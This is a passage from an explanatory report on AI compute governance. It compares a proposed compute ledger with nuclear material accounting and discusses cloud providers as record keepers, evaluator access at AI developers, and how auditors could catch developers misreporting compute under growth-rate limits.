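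The other plant had extracted plutonium from used fuel since 1977. In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that the total was 206 kg short, as The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported. That was nearly 3% of the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. Just over two months later, the government revised the figure to 59 kg. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), officials had traced 106 kg to liquid waste and attributed 29 kg to radioactive decay. Another 12 kg had probably stayed in discarded fuel tubes.

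Inspectors had known about part of the problem for years. They agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste tanks and reported in 1998 that their results differed from the operator's, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The IAEA said it was confident that nobody had diverted material, and it endorsed the revised figures. Lyman, a long-standing critic of the agency's methods, questioned how anyone could derive precise figures from waste and fuel tubes that are hard to measure.

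Workers at the fuel plant accounted for most of the missing plutonium by recovering it. Officials at the extraction plant reduced their shortfall largely by recalculation, and the remaining 59 kg was still more than seven times the amount the IAEA wants to detect. An auditor who doubts the records of an old training run will usually only be able to recalculate.

### A compute ledger

A compute ledger is a record, kept across periods, of the chips a developer controls, the compute they performed and the models it went into. Following the nuclear pattern, it would have these entries:

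- chips owned and rented, with serial numbers and the dates on which they arrived and left;
- chip-hours by use, such as training, experiments, data generation and serving customers;
- training runs, with start and end dates and the operations performed;
- checkpoints and generated data sets that the developer carries into the next year, with the compute used to make them;
- parents and children, meaning the files each run started from and the files it produced;
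- corrections, with the old figure, the new one, the date and the reason.

The chips are countable items, so their numbers should balance exactly. Chip-hours are like plutonium powder in that a small unexplained remainder is normal. The entries for parents and children record model lineage, which has no close equivalent in nuclear accounting.

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements, requires countries to report changes in their stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of each month. Monthly reports would also be useful for compute, because they would make it harder for a developer to rewrite a whole year's records once it knew what the total needed to be.

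The table shows two years of a ledger for the example developer, which is allowed to increase its research compute by 50% in year 1. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as before, so one unit takes about 694,000 chip-hours.

| Entry | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips rented all year | 0 | 8,000 |
| Chip-hours available | 175 million | 245 million |
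| Compute possible in those hours | 252 units | 353 units |
| Main training run | 60 (run A, March to August) | 90 (run B, February to July) |
| What the run started from | Nothing | Model A and data set D |
| Generating data | 20 (data set D) | 30 (data set E) |
| Experiments and failed runs | 20 | 30 |
| Research total | 100 | 150 |
| Serving customers | 140 | 185 |
| Idle time and maintenance | 7 | 10 |
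| Unexplained | 5 | 8 |
| Generated data not yet used | D, 20 units | E, 30 units |

The developer's research total and its main run both grew by exactly 50%. But run B continued from model A, so an auditor who follows the parent entries finds that model B contains 60 + 20 + 90 = 170 units. Model A contained 60, so the compute in the largest model grew by 183%. The auditor couldn't discover this chain from the yearly totals.

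The last row shows the stockpile. At the end of year 1, the developer has a data set that took 30 units to generate and that it hasn't trained on yet.

A dishonest developer might record the 30 units used to make data set E as customer service, then use another 30 units for extra training. Its true research total would be 180 units, but the recorded total would still be 150 and the accounts for year 1 would still balance. An auditor might notice only in year 2, when a run starts from data set E and the ledger has no record of how the developer made it. If the developer also left E off the list of inputs, a re-run with the declared data would not reproduce the next checkpoint.

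If the limit depends on past use, adding 30 hidden units to the year 1 total of 150 also raises the year 2 allowance from 225 to 270. The regulator therefore has to correct the ledger without counting those units toward the allowance.

An invented run in the baseline year is easier to notice. If the developer adds a fictitious failed run of 20 units to year 0, the unexplained compute falls from 5 units to −15, which means the recorded uses exceed what its chips could have done. The developer could answer that its chips ran about 6% faster than the auditor assumed, and the auditor would then have to re-run a sample of real work to measure their speed. The developer could instead subtract the 20 units from the compute recorded for serving customers, but then its customers' bills would be too high for the work recorded.

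A real but useless run passes all these tests. It differs only in that no later model descends from it, which is also true of an honest failure. With 20 extra units spent on such runs, experiments and failed runs would make up a third of research in year 0, compared with a fifth in year 1. That drop just after the baseline year would justify questions, but it wouldn't prove anything.

### Where the comparison fails

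Whatever the records showed, plutonium dust was still inside the glove boxes at Tokai six years after the plant opened. Computing operations, by contrast, don't persist after a chip performs them, so a developer has no closing stock of compute for an inspector to measure. An inspector can't work out the number of operations from the finished weights either, because a well-run project can get the same result from 60 units of compute as a poorly run one gets from 90.

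Re-running old work is the closest equivalent to reweighing nuclear material, but repeating all of run B would take 90 units, or 60% of the developer's allowance for the year. If the developer has deleted the intermediate checkpoints, auditors may not be able to check even a sample of the run.

A material balance can't reveal a secret copy of a file, because the original isn't missing. A plant that ships 10 kg of plutonium has 10 kg less afterwards, but a developer that sells a checkpoint still has it. An auditor also can't confirm that a developer has deleted a data set, since the developer could have kept a copy. Lineage records can expose a hidden file only if the developer trains on it.

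Secrecy is also a greater obstacle for compute records, because a competitor could learn a lot about a developer's research plans from a list of its runs and data sets. The IAEA partly solves this problem for commercially sensitive processes by letting a country ask for a special balance area around one. An auditor could treat a secret project similarly, by measuring the chip time that goes into it and registering fingerprints of the files that come out. The auditor could then account for the project's total compute, but couldn't tell whether its chips trained models or served customers.

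Compute has one advantage over nuclear material, because chips with secure counters could record their operations more exactly than anyone can weigh plutonium dust. But the counters would help only with work done after they were installed.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

When one nuclear plant sends material to another, both measure it. If the sender records 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, inspectors record the 5 kg difference and investigate it. Rented chips allow a similar comparison because the cloud company keeps its own records.

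*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud companies a formal role as record keepers. It finds that these companies already collect much of the necessary information as part of billing and maintenance. This includes the customer's identity, the type of hardware, the hours of use and often the power the chips draw. Customers can disguise their identity to some extent, but altering the billing data would be very difficult or impossible for them. The cloud company normally can't see a customer's code or training data.

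For the 8,000 rented chips in the example, the bills should add up to about 70 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, that is 101 units. If the cloud company assumed 34%, a figure Heim and colleagues use in one calculation, it would record 86. The developer's and cloud company's records could therefore differ by 15 units, or 30% of the developer's permitted increase, even if both were honest. The auditor should compare the hours first and settle the speed separately, using measurements from the chips.

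A developer could also start training a model with one cloud company and continue with another, so that neither sees a large run. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies record operations per second as well as total operations, because a very large cluster would then attract attention even if the customer rented it only briefly. They also want common reporting standards, so that regulators can combine records from different companies. Under a growth-rate limit, regulators would have to combine records of every rental, since many small ones can add up to a large yearly total.

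Cloud companies are less able to tell what the computing was for. Researchers have trained software to identify the type of AI model from chip data, with 95% accuracy across ten types. Heim and colleagues warn that real workloads vary more than those in the tests, that a 5% error rate may be too high, and that some customers would try to disguise their work.

The main gap is the chips the developer owns, which make up 20,000 of its 28,000 chips in year 1. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that run their own data centres. But one company would then write both the sender's and the receiver's records, so the auditor would need independent evidence, such as chip purchases and electricity bills.

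### What evaluators inside the companies could see in 2026

METR's access at Anthropic is the best available test of how much a developer will show an outsider. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

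Auditors can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The first and last of these restrictions would make a compute ledger much harder to check. An auditor who doesn't know a model's architecture can't check a run by multiplying parameters by tokens, and would have to rely on chip logs. It would also be hard, without customer data, to confirm that 185 units served customers or that a training set didn't come from customers' conversations.

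Anthropic's other evaluators see less than METR does. Those at the lowest of the company's three levels of access carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. METR's access is voluntary, so it could end before anyone compared the fifth year of a ledger with the first.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also raises the question of who the auditors are. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. At the White House in September, leading AI companies committed to independent external auditors, but they still largely control what outsiders may see. As of early December 2026, no published arrangement appears to include a yearly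 audit of compute.

### The auditor's task under the two kinds of limit

The table compares a fixed threshold for each model with a growth-rate limit that depends on a company's past use.

| Item | Fixed compute threshold | Growth-rate limit based on past use |
|---|---|---|
| History needed | What went into each large model | The company's total for the baseline year and every year since |
| Keeping records | Until the model passes the threshold or the developer stops building on it | As long as the limit lasts |
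| New counting method | Recount models near the threshold | Recount the baseline and later years |
| Merger of two companies | No change, unless they combine their models | Combine two histories without double counting |
| Rented cloud compute | Match rentals to large runs | Match every rental to a company and a year |
| Company with no history | Same test as for everyone else | Assign a baseline and check that the company is really new |

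The IAEA requires countries to keep nuclear records for at least five years, which would be too short for a compute baseline. If a developer had 100 units of compute in year 0 but reported 120, a limit of 50% annual growth would allow it 228 extra units in year 6. By then, a five-year rule would have let it destroy its year 0 records.

An auditor can easily correct for a change in counting method if the ledger is detailed enough. Suppose the regulator ignored generated data in year 0 and begins to count it in year 1. The developer's total appears to rise from 80 units to 150, or by 88%. Adding the 20 units for data set D to year 0 raises that year's total to 100, so the increase is 50%. The auditor can make this correction only if the developer recorded those units before it had to count them. A regulator should therefore collect records of chip-hours for every use, including uses that the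 limit currently exempts.

In a merger, the auditor has to look for work that both companies recorded. If the example developer buys a company that used 40 units in year 0, and both counted the same joint run of 10 units, the combined baseline is 130 units instead of 140. The auditor also needs records of the work done before the merger, as with chips sold mid-year.

A new company has no earlier records, so its first report should list its chips and every model or data set it starts with, much as a country that joins the nuclear safeguards system first reports all its nuclear material. If a supposedly new company starts from another developer's unreleased checkpoint, the file's fingerprint will match an entry in that developer's ledger. The regulator can then ask whether the two companies are really separate.

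Established developers would also have trouble with their first report, since they did their older runs before anyone required a ledger. In 2002, European inspectors found an unacceptable amount of plutonium unaccounted for at the Cadarache plant in France. Part of the later explanation was that historical material had been poorly defined, and the inspectors took at least two years to accept the explanation, according to Lyman. A compute regulator could avoid a similar dispute by using two estimates for a poorly documented run. If the run took between 50 and 70 units of compute, the regulator could count 50 toward the developer's baseline and 70 toward any model built from that run, so the developer would gain nothing from having lost its records.
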